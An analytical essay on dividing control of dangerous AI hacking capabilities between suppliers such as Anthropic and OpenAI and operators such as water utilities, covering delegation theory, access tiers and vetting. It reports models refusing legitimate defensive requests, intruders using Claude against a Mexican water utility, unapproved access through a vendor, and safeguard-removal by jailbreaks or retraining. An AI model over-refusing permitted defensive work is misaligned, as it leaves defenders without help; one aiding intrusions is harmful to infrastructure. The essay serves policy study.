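# Dividing responsibility between suppliers and operators of dangerous AI capabilities

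## Suppliers, operators and the two ways an arrangement can fail

Companies and states regularly provide dangerous tools to others. For example, an AI company sells access to a model that can break into computer systems, or a government ships missiles to an allied army. The supplier is the party that makes or owns the tool and provides it to another. The operator (a "deployer" in EU law) is the party that uses it in its own setting. Because the supplier usually cannot watch how the tool is used, the two have to agree on who may use it and for what, who checks its use, who can stop it, and who is responsible for any harm.

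In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software and at writing exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break in. In June it extended the programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more, some of them in water and power, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A water utility in that group might use the model to check the software that runs its pumps. The model would return a list of flaws and, if the engineers asked, an exploit for each one. The utility would then know what to repair, but it would also have working instructions for attacking a water plant, and other towns may well run the same software.

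The capability is dangerous because it can serve both attack and defence. In summer 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used an earlier Claude model to re-create attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports the laboratory's estimate that the work took three hours instead of several weeks. When a tool for getting past a Windows security feature failed, the model switched to another known technique on its own. The aim was defensive, since a team that can replay an attack quickly can change the plant's defences and check whether the change stops the attack.

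A few months later, between December 2025 and February 2026, intruders sought much the same help from the same family of models. They broke into the office network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and used Claude to plan the intrusion, write tools, study manuals for the plant's control system and list default passwords. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*, the security firm Dragos concluded that the intruders had not set out to attack industrial controls. Claude helped them find the control system and work out a route towards it, but they failed to get in.

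### Misuse and non-use

Misuse is use of the tool for purposes the supplier forbade, whether by the operator, its staff or someone who stole its access. An engineer at the utility who tries the exploits on a neighbouring town's plant commits misuse, and so does a stranger who does the same with the engineer's password. Vetting the operator does little to stop the stranger. In April 2026 a group of hobbyists from an online forum reached Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's systems and used it regularly, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in OKDIARIO's *Anthropic kept Mythos away from the public because it was too dangerous*. They seem to have been curious rather than malicious, but Anthropic had never approved them.

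Non-use occurs when the operator is unable or unwilling to use the tool for the purpose it was supplied for. It gets less attention than misuse, but it is probably more likely at a small water utility.

The best numbers on this come from a programme far simpler than any AI model. The Cyber Readiness Institute, with Microsoft's sponsorship, offered utilities a free course on passwords, software updates, phishing and file storage, meant to take about six weeks. Its staff telephoned more than 1,000 utilities. The institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* reports that 113 registered interest, 72 began and 43 finished. Respondents, some of whom were their utility's only employee, most often said that a lack of security staff might stop them acting on the training, followed by a lack of money.

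The institute also credits its coaches with helping utilities finish, giving completion rates of 76.7 percent for utilities with a coach and 23.3 percent for those without. These figures add up to 100 and match 33 and 10 of the 43 finishers, so they are probably shares of the finishers, not completion rates. If so, 10 of the 12 utilities without a coach finished, compared with 33 of the 60 with one. Although the pilot is good evidence that utilities drop out, it is therefore poor evidence that coaching keeps them in.

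Price explains some of the rest. DEF CON Franklin, a project that sends volunteer security experts to small rural utilities, looked at the free services that security companies offer them and found most useless in practice. One required utilities to buy an expensive device, and another required a consultant to interpret the data. Cybersecurity Dive, which reported the finding, also spoke to the superintendent of public works in Wilder, Idaho, who runs a town of 1,500 with two or three people and whose first concern is that the water keeps flowing. Project Watershed 250, a federal pilot that started in Texas on 31 August 2026, offers this kind of utility free security and AI tools for six months. Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) reported that the pilot began while at least 12 states were responding to suspected Iranian cyberattacks.

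Even an operator that runs the model can struggle to fix the flaws it finds. Glasswing's first partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws within weeks, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) identified the bottleneck as checking, reporting and repairing them. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and reports flaws to the maintainers, many of them volunteers. By 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Some patches were still to come, and others probably went uncounted, but several maintainers had already asked the company to slow down. The maintainers never asked for the tool, so they are only loosely comparable to a utility that chooses to use it. Still, a utility with one engineer has no obvious way to do better, and attackers would have reason to steal its records of any flaws it had found but not fixed.

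A safeguard against one failure can make the other more likely. The bluntest safeguard against misuse is to give only a few users access. In May 2026, companies in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment, were complaining that Anthropic had left them out of its Mythos rollout. One person familiar with the discussions told reporters that the people choosing the first recipients "weren't thinking in those terms", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026).

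Refusals do similar damage to defenders who already have access. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests that students had put to AI models while defending live systems in a national competition. The models refused or evaded 12.2 percent of all requests, and 43.8 percent of those about system hardening, which means closing off ways in before an attacker finds them. The refusal rate was 21.8 percent for requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6 percent for the rest, perhaps because attackers also claim to have permission. The models date from 2024 and the researchers detected refusals by matching phrases, so the percentages should not be read as current rates. But in October 2026 Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, through which infrastructure operators can now apply for its strongest models, still warned approved users to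 expect some refusals of permitted work.

That scheme also requires applicants to use multi-factor authentication and to replace their access keys at least every seven days. Both are sensible precautions against theft. But multi-factor authentication is one of the first things the Cyber Readiness Institute's course teaches, which suggests that many utilities don't have it yet and would not qualify.

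Measures that help more defenders use a dangerous capability also increase the risk of unauthorised access. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that an open letter from OpenAI, Anthropic and others in August 2026 urged AI companies to give defenders their most capable models during major incidents, along with money, training and hands-on help. Each added utility, contractor and helper has a login that could be stolen, and the hobbyists got in through a vendor. Anthropic's programme for state and local governments, which includes some water districts, is a compromise. It offers up to $15 million in credits and weekly support from Anthropic's engineers, but only for models already on public sale, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*.

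### The vocabulary of delegation

In economists' general account of such bargains, a principal delegates a task to an agent that has its own interests and information. The political scientist Stephen Biddle applied this account to American military aid, and most of the arms examples below come from his *Building Security Forces & Stabilizing Nations* (2017).

| Term | Meaning | In arms supply | In AI supply |
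|---|---|---|---|
| Principal and agent | One who delegates a task, and one who carries it out with interests and information of its own | The United States arms Iraq's army so that it need not send its own. | Anthropic gives a utility a model so that the utility will secure its own plant. |
| Interest gap | How far the operator's preferred use of the tool lies from the supplier's | The supplier wants an army that can beat insurgents; a ruler who fears a coup wants a weaker one. | The supplier wants flaws closed this month; the utility has lead pipes to replace first. |
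| Hidden type | A trait the agent had before the deal, such as skill or intent, that the principal cannot observe | A government knows, as its supplier does not, whether it will fill training places with loyalists. | An applicant knows whether anyone on its staff can repair what the model finds. |
| Hidden action | Conduct of the agent that the principal cannot observe, such as how hard it tries | Officers sell donated equipment on the black market. | A utility scans its systems, files the results and changes nothing. |
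| Agency loss | The gap between the outcome the principal wanted and the one delegation produced | After more than $25 billion in American aid, Iraq's army collapsed at Mosul in 2014. | A year after receiving the model, the plant has a longer list of known holes and the same defences. |

In ordinary commerce, a principal can often ignore hidden action and pay for results. Biddle explains that this fails in war, where the supplier cannot tell whether an army lost because it shirked or because war is uncertain. The problem is worse in computer security, where a utility that suffers no break-in may have patched everything or may have escaped attackers' notice.

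The theory fits the water utilities less well in another respect, because it is mainly about agents who could do the work but would rather not, and its usual remedies are rewards and threats. A utility with one employee has too few staff, and threats won't change that. The supplier needs to know which kind of operator it has so that it doesn't waste money and engineers on one that is unwilling to do the work, or penalties on one that is unable to.

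### Three forms of supply

What a supplier can see and stop depends heavily on where the model runs.

Most AI companies keep the model on their own servers and let operators send it requests. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this idea its name. It distinguishes use controls, which govern who may use a system and for what, from controls on modification and reproduction, which stop the user from altering or copying the system to escape the use controls. Keeping the model on the supplier's servers supports both, because the operator never holds a copy. Shevlane compares the arrangement to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The supplier can read requests, block some, suspend an account, or withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful. Under its verification scheme, Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or end access at its sole discretion and generally requires customers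 to let it keep records of use. Some customers instead get zero data retention, which means the supplier keeps no record of prompts and responses after processing them and gives up much of its power to investigate later.

Even full records cover only what happens on the server. An exploit written by the model is text, and the supplier cannot recall it once the operator has copied it elsewhere. The supplier can tell from the logs that a utility has stopped logging in, but not whether anyone installed a patch.

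Some operators, such as a military command or a plant whose control network has no link to the internet, cannot send their data outside. The supplier can instead install the model inside the operator's closed network. The closest arrangement in Shevlane is a local copy with restrictions built into the software and protection against tampering. The model's trained refusals still work inside the closed network, but the supplier sees only the records that the operator chooses to pass on. It can try to stop misuse only by withholding updates and support, enforcing the contract, or relying on a lock fitted before delivery. The supplier may still own the copy and can ask for it back, but ownership alone does not let it switch the copy off.

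In the loosest arrangement, the supplier permanently hands over the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The operator can then run the model anywhere, copy it and retrain it. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) describe in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* how those who modify a model can remove its safeguards, sometimes by accident while improving it for a legitimate purpose. They expect the risk to be greater once the weights have been released. The original developer cannot foresee every modification, and the modifier may know too little about the original model to judge the effects of the change.

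A supplier that hands over a model's weights in effect gives up control of them, and holding back another part of the package does not help much. Microsoft researchers once released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because they worried about what it would say. As Shevlane points out, users could do nothing with the model until they found a substitute for that code online, and then they had full use of it.

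### When the operator is the stronger party

In the water case, the supplier is a large company and the operator is a small public body. Often the operator is the more powerful party. A government that buys an AI model can also regulate the company that made it, and how it uses that power can affect every other operator. Cyber Security News reported that on 12 June 2026 Anthropic suspended its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all its Glasswing partners, which left infrastructure defenders without their most advanced tool for finding flaws. Lawfare reported in October that the US Commerce Department had used export controls to force the withdrawal. The utilities had not broken any terms, but they were without the models until 1 July.

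The roles of principal and agent can also reverse. A ministry that commissions a model is a principal, and has to trust the company to deliver what it promised. Hidden action is then a problem for both sides, because the company cannot see what the ministry does with the model's answers, and the ministry cannot easily see what the company records or changes if the model runs on the company's servers.

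The stronger side does not always get its way, because each side needs something the other has. In the water-plant experiment, Anthropic had the model, while the national laboratory had the simulated plant and the people who understood it. Anthropic says neither could have done the work alone. Iraq was far weaker than the United States, yet it could respond to American conditions by turning to Iran.

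A supplier's tasks come in a rough order. It first decides whether to hand over the tool and how much discretion to give with it. It chooses operators, sets each one's level of access, and tries to find out whether they are able and willing to use the tool. The two sides then divide the decisions and agree on limits. Once the tool is in use, somebody has to monitor it, which has a much longer record in arms transfers than in AI. If monitoring reveals a problem, the supplier can offer the operator rewards, threaten it or cut it off. If harm has already occurred, the law has to determine who is liable.

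## Deciding whether to hand over the tool, and with how much discretion

A supplier hands over a tool because the operator knows something the supplier does not, or can do the job more cheaply. An engineer at a water utility knows which pumps can safely go offline overnight and which controllers tend to fail. An AI company could send staff to learn this in one town, but hardly in thousands. Biddle treats all delegation as a way to save money, with the saving reduced by whatever the principal spends on watching the agent.

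The supplier has to weigh the value of the operator's knowledge against the gap between their interests, and that gap is often wide where help is most needed. Biddle used votes at the United Nations as a rough measure of shared interests and found that the United States is less likely to give military aid to states whose interests are close to its own. This is because countries like Switzerland and Canada don't need the aid, while those that do tend to be badly governed, which also makes their rulers' aims diverge from Washington's.

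### A worked example

Economists have a standard model of this trade-off. Suppose an engineer wants an AI model's help to prove that a flaw in her plant's software is real. The help can range from 0 (none) to 1 (a complete working exploit). The right amount, t, depends on the plant. Only the engineer knows t, and as far as the supplier can tell, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

The supplier wants to give t. The engineer wants t + b, where b is the interest gap, because a leaked exploit would mostly endanger other towns. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the help given and the help that side wanted, so the supplier loses 0.04 from an error of 0.2 and 0.16 from an error of 0.4. Giving too little help is as bad as giving too much by the same amount, since a flaw that nobody can prove tends to go unfixed.

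If the supplier decides alone, its best choice is the midpoint, 1/2. Its average loss is then

∫₀¹ (1/2 − t)² dt = 1/12 ≈ 0.083.

If the engineer decides freely, she takes t + b every time, and the supplier loses b². The supplier therefore does better by delegating freely than by deciding alone when b² is below 1/12, or a gap below about 0.29.

Now let the supplier set a ceiling, c. The engineer takes t + b as long as that is no more than c, which is true for t up to c − b. For any higher t she takes c. The supplier's average loss is

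L(c) = (c − b)b² + ∫ (c − t)² dt, with t running from c − b to 1,

which works out as

L(c) = (c − b)b² + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

As the ceiling rises, this loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)². The rate is zero at c = 1 − b, which is the best ceiling, and putting that value back in gives

L(1 − b) = (1 − 2b)b² + (2/3)b³ = b² − (4/3)b³.

For b = 0.2 the loss is 0.040 − 0.011 = 0.029. For b = 0.4 it is 0.160 − 0.085 = 0.075.

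| Interest gap b | Best ceiling | Share of cases where the engineer gets what she wants | Loss if the supplier decides alone | Loss under free delegation | Loss with the best ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 80% | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 60% | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 40% | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 20% | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

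At a gap of 0.4, the supplier's average loss is almost twice as large under free delegation as when it decides alone, but it is smallest under delegation with a ceiling. The engineer hits the ceiling of 0.6 whenever t is above 0.2, and the average value of t in those cases is also 0.6. The ceiling is therefore what the supplier would choose itself if it knew only that she wanted more than that. In the other fifth of cases, she chooses less because the plant needs little, and the supplier accepts some excess in order to use her knowledge. The advantage is small, and the supplier would do better to decide alone if enforcing the ceiling added more than 0.009 per case to its loss.

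The same arithmetic applies when an operator wants to use the tool less than the supplier would like. A utility that would rather replace its lead pipes wants t − b, and by symmetry the best rule is a floor at b, so the utility must use the tool at least that much and may use it more. Floors are harder to apply than ceilings because a supplier can block requests but can't make the utility send them.

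### What the theory adds

Bengt Holmström posed the problem in this form in 1977, with a principal who fixes a set of permitted actions and an agent who picks from it. Later economists disagree about how much he proved. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, credit him with showing that a single unbroken range of actions is best under the assumptions above. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, say he considered only such ranges and proved that a best one exists. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, have since proved that no binding rule in this model has a lower average loss than the ceiling at 1 − b, even if the rule uses lotteries. Once b exceeds 1/2, the best rule gives the agent no discretion.

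The result depends on every value of t being equally likely. Alonso and Matouschek also studied a case where small needs are common and large ones rare. In that case, a ceiling is best only if the interest gap is smaller than a number that measures how slowly needs become rarer as they get larger. With a larger gap, the principal should decide alone. If most repairs need only a description of the flaw and very few need a working exploit, even a modest gap could rule out delegation. More generally, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) found in *Optimal delegation* that a single range is best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

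A supplier could also keep the decision and ask the engineer what she needs, allowing for her reason to exaggerate. At b = 0.2, the most she can credibly convey in one message is whether t is above or below 0.1. The supplier then gives 0.55 or 0.05 and loses 0.061 on average, which is less than it would lose by deciding blind but more than the 0.040 it would lose by delegating freely. If b is 1/4 or more, she can't credibly convey anything in a single message. Dessein (2002) showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that delegating is better than asking as long as the conflict is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

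Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually hurts the principal unless the conflict is extreme. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* contests this with a model in which a veto is better at any feasible level of conflict, provided that it deters the agent from proposing bad projects and that such projects are likely enough. Misuse is a bad project in this sense, but it is presumably rare among vetted utilities, so the case for a veto there has to rest on how much harm one incident could do. The economists Foerster and Habermacher found that payments can shift the principal's choice from keeping the decision to delegating it.

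All these results assume that the agent already knows t. A utility with one employee may first have to find it out, and how hard it tries depends partly on how much influence it will have over the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, the principal and the agent both put effort into learning which projects are good. If a principal with formal authority learns the answer, she picks the project she prefers. If she learns nothing, she approves whatever an informed agent proposes, so the agent has real authority.

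Suppose that the supplier learns the answer half the time, and that its favourite project is worth half as much to the operator as the operator's own favourite. If the operator learns the answer itself, its expected benefit rises by half the value of its favourite project when the supplier has the final say, and by three-quarters of that value when the operator does. Handing over the decision therefore gives the operator more reason to put effort into learning the answer, but the supplier gives up control.

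A supplier that keeps the final say may still have little control. Aghion and Tirole describe overloaded principals who approve proposals because they have no time to study them, and an AI company that promised to review every request from hundreds of utilities would soon do the same. Their analysis suggests that a principal should delegate decisions that matter more to the agent than to itself, and keep those that affect outsiders or that it already understands well. On that view, a utility should choose which pumps to test, while the supplier should decide whether to release an exploit for software that many towns use.

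Ball and Gao looked for the rule that best motivates an agent to learn. The rule often sets a ceiling on the agent's actions and also forbids those around the one it would choose if it had learned nothing, which makes staying ignorant less attractive. Under some conditions the principal even prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one, because it can then rule out the ignorant agent's favourite action while giving up less itself. Such pressure could work on a utility that has the staff but has not made the effort, though it would do little for one whose only engineer has no spare hours.

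### Refusing, operating for the client, or handing over

In the worked example, a supplier that decides alone still runs the model on the utility's behalf and gives everyone a middling amount of help. If it refuses instead, it gives 0 every time, and the average loss is the average of t², or 1/3. This is four times the loss from operating the tool for the client, and more than the loss from free delegation for any gap below about 0.58. Refusal therefore makes sense mainly when running the tool is too dangerous or too expensive even for the supplier.

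If the supplier operates the tool itself, it gives up the engineer's local knowledge, but even a little of that knowledge would greatly reduce the loss. If the supplier's staff could visit the plant and establish whether t lies in the upper or lower half of the range, the average loss would fall from 1/12 to 1/48, or 0.021, compared with 0.029 from capped delegation at a gap of 0.2. The staff would have to find this out for themselves, because the utility would have reason to exaggerate, and the advantage would disappear if the visit added more than about 0.008 to the loss per case. Aghion and Tirole make a similar point about companies, arguing that because headquarters' time is scarce, the activities it runs itself should have to meet a higher standard than those it delegates.

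A military supplier that operates for the client has to send its own army, which is the expense that aid is meant to avoid. Anthropic takes a similar approach when it scans open-source software itself, so nobody outside the company needs access to the model. But most of the flaws it reported still had no known patch months later, so the client still needs capable people even when the supplier keeps control of the tool.

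Most AI supply falls between these options, with the tool running on the supplier's servers. The supplier can block some requests, so in the terms of the worked example this is delegation with a ceiling. Handing over the weights comes close to free delegation, even if the contract sets a ceiling.

### Where dangerous AI departs from the model

In the model, the loss from free delegation to an engineer with a gap of 0.2 never exceeds 0.04 in any single case. A dangerous capability carries a small chance of a loss far larger than any ordinary mistake. Suppose a thief might steal the engineer's access, take as much help as the ceiling allows, and do damage in proportion to it, up to 100 at full power. On the same scale, the worst ordinary mistake causes a loss of 1. If b is the gap and k is the probability of theft times 100, the best ceiling becomes 1 − √(b² + k).

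With a 1 in 2,000 chance of theft per case, the best ceiling falls from 0.8 to 0.7 and the average loss rises from 0.029 to 0.067. Delegation is still better, because the average loss from deciding alone is 0.083. With a 1 in 1,000 chance, the best ceiling is 0.63 and the average loss is 0.100, so the supplier should run the tool itself, assuming that its own copy is safe. Doubling the chance of theft therefore reverses the decision, and nobody can estimate that chance to within a factor of two. If a catastrophe is possible even when the supplier runs the tool, for instance because the results it sends back are dangerous, the same calculation begins to favour refusal.

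A supplier that can't put odds on the possible cases might prefer to guard against the worst one. He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a principal who does this in *Delegation without Priors*. In their model, a fixed ceiling doesn't reduce the worst loss, which is 0.04 at a gap of 0.2 with or without it. Free delegation remains the best simple rule up to a gap of 1/2, because a supplier that decides alone can lose as much as 1/4 when the plant needs everything or nothing. Worst-case reasoning favours caution only if the supplier counts harms like the thief's, which this model leaves out.

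He and colleagues found that lotteries improve the guarantee. The best rule always offers one low default action, never offers the actions just above it, and sometimes offers a higher range with randomly drawn limits. At a gap of 0.4, it cuts the worst expected loss from 0.160 to 0.126. A public utility would probably not accept a security decision made by lottery. A supplier could offer the low default and exclude the actions just above it without using a lottery, but it would lose the improved guarantee.

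Ceilings are also hard to enforce. At a gap of 0.4, if the ceiling holds in a share h of cases and the engineer gets whatever she wants in the rest, the average loss is 0.160 − 0.085h. That is below the 0.083 from deciding alone only if the ceiling holds at least about 90 percent of the time. At a gap of 0.2, the supplier would delegate even without a ceiling. The decision to delegate therefore depends on enforcement for operators with gaps between about 0.29 and 0.5.

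A supplier can try to reach 90 percent when the tool runs on its own servers. If it releases the weights, it has little hope of reaching that level against a determined user, who can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that such a user can also jailbreak the model by writing prompts that defeat its refusals. The supplier should therefore host the tool for operators in the middle range, or run it for them, rather than hand it over.

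The supplier often doesn't know the operator's bias either. Suppose that half of all applicants share the supplier's aims exactly, with b = 0, and the other half have a gap of 0.4. A supplier that could tell them apart would give the first group free choice and the second a ceiling of 0.6, and would lose 0.037 on average. If it can't tell them apart, its best single ceiling is 1 minus the square root of the average of b², or 0.72, and it loses 0.044. Finding out which applicants are which is therefore worth at most the difference, about 0.006 per case.

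He and colleagues show that a principal who knows only the largest possible gap, and wants protection against the worst case, should use the rule designed for that gap. A supplier that applied the same caution to a simple ceiling would set it at 0.6 for everyone and lose 0.048 on average. The extra loss would fall on trustworthy applicants, who would hit the ceiling in 40 percent of cases although they want exactly what the supplier wants. If the supplier can't rule out a gap above 1/2, the best simple worst-case rule leaves no discretion, so the supplier would have to operate the tool itself or refuse.

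The last departure is that a supplier cannot always take the tool back. Aghion and Tirole describe what they call contingent delegation, in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can stop it later at a cost. The principal steps in only when letting the agent continue would cause a large loss. A supplier can do this with a model it hosts, but not with one whose weights it has released. OpenAI gave up this option for its GPT-OSS models when it made their weights public in August 2025. According to the OECD, some praised the release for its transparency, while others feared it would speed up malicious use.

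Whether a supplier should hand over a tool can depend on whether it can take the tool back. Suppose that an operator is equally likely to have a gap of 0.1 or 0.6, that it will use the tool freely for ten months, and that its conduct in the first month reveals which gap it has. If the supplier can't take the tool back, its average loss is 0.185 a month. It would lose only 0.083 a month by deciding alone, so it should not hand the tool over. If it can take the tool back, it still loses an average of 0.185 in the first month. After that, it either leaves the tool with an operator whose gap is 0.1, losing 0.010 a month, or takes it back from one whose gap is 0.6 and decides alone, losing 0.083. The average over the ten months is 0.061 a month, so supplying the tool is worthwhile. This assumes that the supplier can see what happens in the first month. A supplier that keeps no records, or whose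 model runs inside the operator's closed network, may learn nothing in time.

Operators have their own reasons to want a copy that nobody can withdraw. After the suspension of June 2026, a utility that expects another interruption has less reason to train its staff on the tool. The supplier can promise not to interfere below an agreed ceiling, but Alonso and Matouschek (2004) show that this promise is credible only if the supplier has enough to lose in future dealings. Otherwise, the best the supplier can do is offer a short menu of fixed options.

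## Choosing who gets access and how much

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both offered their models' hacking abilities in a few tiers. The public got each model with strict safeguards, and applicants who passed a set of checks could move up to tiers with looser ones. In the worked example's terms, each tier is a ceiling, and the checks help the supplier decide which ceiling suits each applicant.

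The safeguards are separate filters, which block many requests, and the model's own training, which leads it to refuse some of the rest. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its general models block most security work. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company's lower tier, Daybreak Blue, removes the filters, and its upper tier, Daybreak Red, provides models trained to refuse less.

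### From application to access

When a water utility applies to Anthropic's programme, an administrator of its account must first give the utility's legal name, address and registration number to show that it is a real organisation. Someone applying alone shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona, an identity-checking company, verifies organisations before OpenAI makes its own assessment.

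The applicant then describes its security work and how it will use the model. An impostor can write a convincing description, so Anthropic asks for evidence in the higher tiers. A small firm that sells penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems) can qualify without formal accreditation if it has a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report or client reference. Anthropic prefers links to public registries and warns that a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

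Next, the applicant attests to its own security. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest tier will require phishing-resistant login and will no longer accept long-lived access keys. The middle tier also requires organisation-controlled devices, limits on outbound network traffic and background checks on staff. Anthropic can enforce the rule on keys through its software, but it presumably has to take the applicant's word for the background checks. OpenAI requires individuals to use a physical security key.

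Anthropic aims to answer applications for its lowest tier in two days and for its middle tier in two weeks, though demand has slowed responses for the middle tier. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait. After approval, most organisations still need an administrator to choose which staff get access, but on Anthropic's Team plans every user gets it. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days, and Anthropic can later narrow or withdraw access it has approved.

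### What each tier allows

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals, including infrastructure operators and open-source maintainers | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking whether a flaw is real | No penetration testing |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Testing firms and organisations with their own teams of authorised attackers | Penetration testing and writing exploits | 75 users; filters still block ransomware and tests of high-risk safety systems |
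| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight software | Attacks on critical systems, with permission | 25 users; review with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work like that in Anthropic's lowest tier | The newest general models keep their standard safeguards |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing and writing exploits, with specialised models | Separate approval for the strongest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber |

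Anthropic forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion, physical damage, mass destruction of data and interference in elections. It also says running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify an organisation for Specialized Access. A water utility would normally get Defense Access, which lets it confirm a flaw in its software. If it wanted Claude to attack its live pump controls as a test, it would probably have to apply for the top tier.

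Anthropic reviews every application for that tier with the US government. Officials may know things about an applicant that no company could find out. But a European grid operator that wanted to test its own network would need a review involving a foreign government. Organisations already in Project Glasswing moved into the tier without a new review for the models they were using, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*.

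A utility without security staff may do better to hire a firm that has access. Anthropic lets approved security firms use its model for clients if it has separately approved the service. The firm's staff run the model and review the results, and the client never sends it a prompt. OpenAI forbids members to extend Daybreak to their customers but has a separate programme for partners. Hiring such firms requires fewer logins than giving every utility access, though an attacker who broke into one firm might reach the systems of many clients.

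### How much the tiers restrict an attacker

Anthropic tested its safeguards on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in which a model must plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each challenge under each level of access. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

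ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reported that the model's success rate with no safeguards was 67.6 percent, practically the same as 34 out of 50 (68 percent). On this test, therefore, the filters gave no protection against a malicious user who had obtained Red Team Access. Anthropic would have to rely on keeping such people out or noticing what they did.

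OpenAI found a similar jump between its tiers. It measured how often its models responded to requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5 percent of these requests with standard safeguards and 2.0 percent under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 percent. OpenAI counted responses, so the figures don't show how many of the resulting attacks would have worked.

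These tests are good evidence that the lower tiers withhold a great deal of offensive help. They are much weaker evidence that those tiers are useful to defenders, because a tier could score perfectly on both tests by refusing everything, and neither company was measuring how often the safeguards block an engineer who is analysing malware or confirming a flaw.

Anthropic's results also don't show how well Defense Access would withstand a patient attacker, who could split an operation into innocent-looking requests or try again after each block. The sample was small, and with four successes in 50 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 19 percent. That range assumes the trials were independent, which they probably weren't, since all 50 came from the same ten challenges. Anthropic ran the test on Opus 5.5, although every tier also includes Claude Mythos, its strongest family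 of models for hacking.

A higher tier isn't always better for defence. In a test of finding flaws and reporting them clearly, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general model it was built from. The company thinks this is because the specialised model sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. A utility that mainly needs to know what to repair might gain little from Daybreak Red.

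### The arithmetic of vetting

Suppose that 10,000 people apply and 1 percent of them are malicious. Vetting stops 90 percent of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the honest ones. At these hypothetical rates, even fairly accurate vetting admits 10 malicious applicants and rejects 990 honest ones.

| Applicants | Admitted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 90 | 100 |
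| Honest | 8,910 | 990 | 9,900 |
| Total | 8,920 | 1,080 | 10,000 |

The supplier admits ten malicious applicants, about one in 890 of those admitted. Of the 1,080 people it rejects, 990, or about 92 percent, are honest. Rejection is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, and a supplier that treated it as proof would mostly punish defenders.

Now suppose that stricter vetting would let in five malicious applicants instead of ten, but would wrongly reject 20 percent of honest applicants instead of 10 percent. The supplier would turn away another 990 honest applicants to stop five malicious ones, or 198 for each. Stricter vetting is worthwhile only if one malicious user would do more harm than 198 honest users would prevent.

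By the crude measure of Anthropic's test, ten attackers with Defense Access would complete about as many operations as one with Red Team Access, if each made the same number of attempts. It therefore makes sense to approve people quickly for Defense Access, the lower tier, and to spend more time on applications for Red Team Access. The harm done by wrongly rejecting a defender also depends on what the public models can do. Anthropic began letting users of its general model Fable 5.1 look for flaws but not write exploits for them, so a rejected defender can still do some of the work.

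Letting people reapply helps honest applicants but also gives malicious ones another chance. If everyone rejected in the example applied once more and faced the same odds, 891 more honest applicants and nine more malicious ones would get access. In practice the odds would change, because an honest firm can supply a missing certificate and an impostor may learn which part of its story failed.

Some honest applicants fail for reasons unrelated to trust. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user wrote that they had had access since April, then opened a new account on the advice of OpenAI support to meet the new login rules. The user passed Persona's identity check, but OpenAI's site still showed that it couldn't verify them or that the account was ineligible. We can't judge from one complaint how often this happens.

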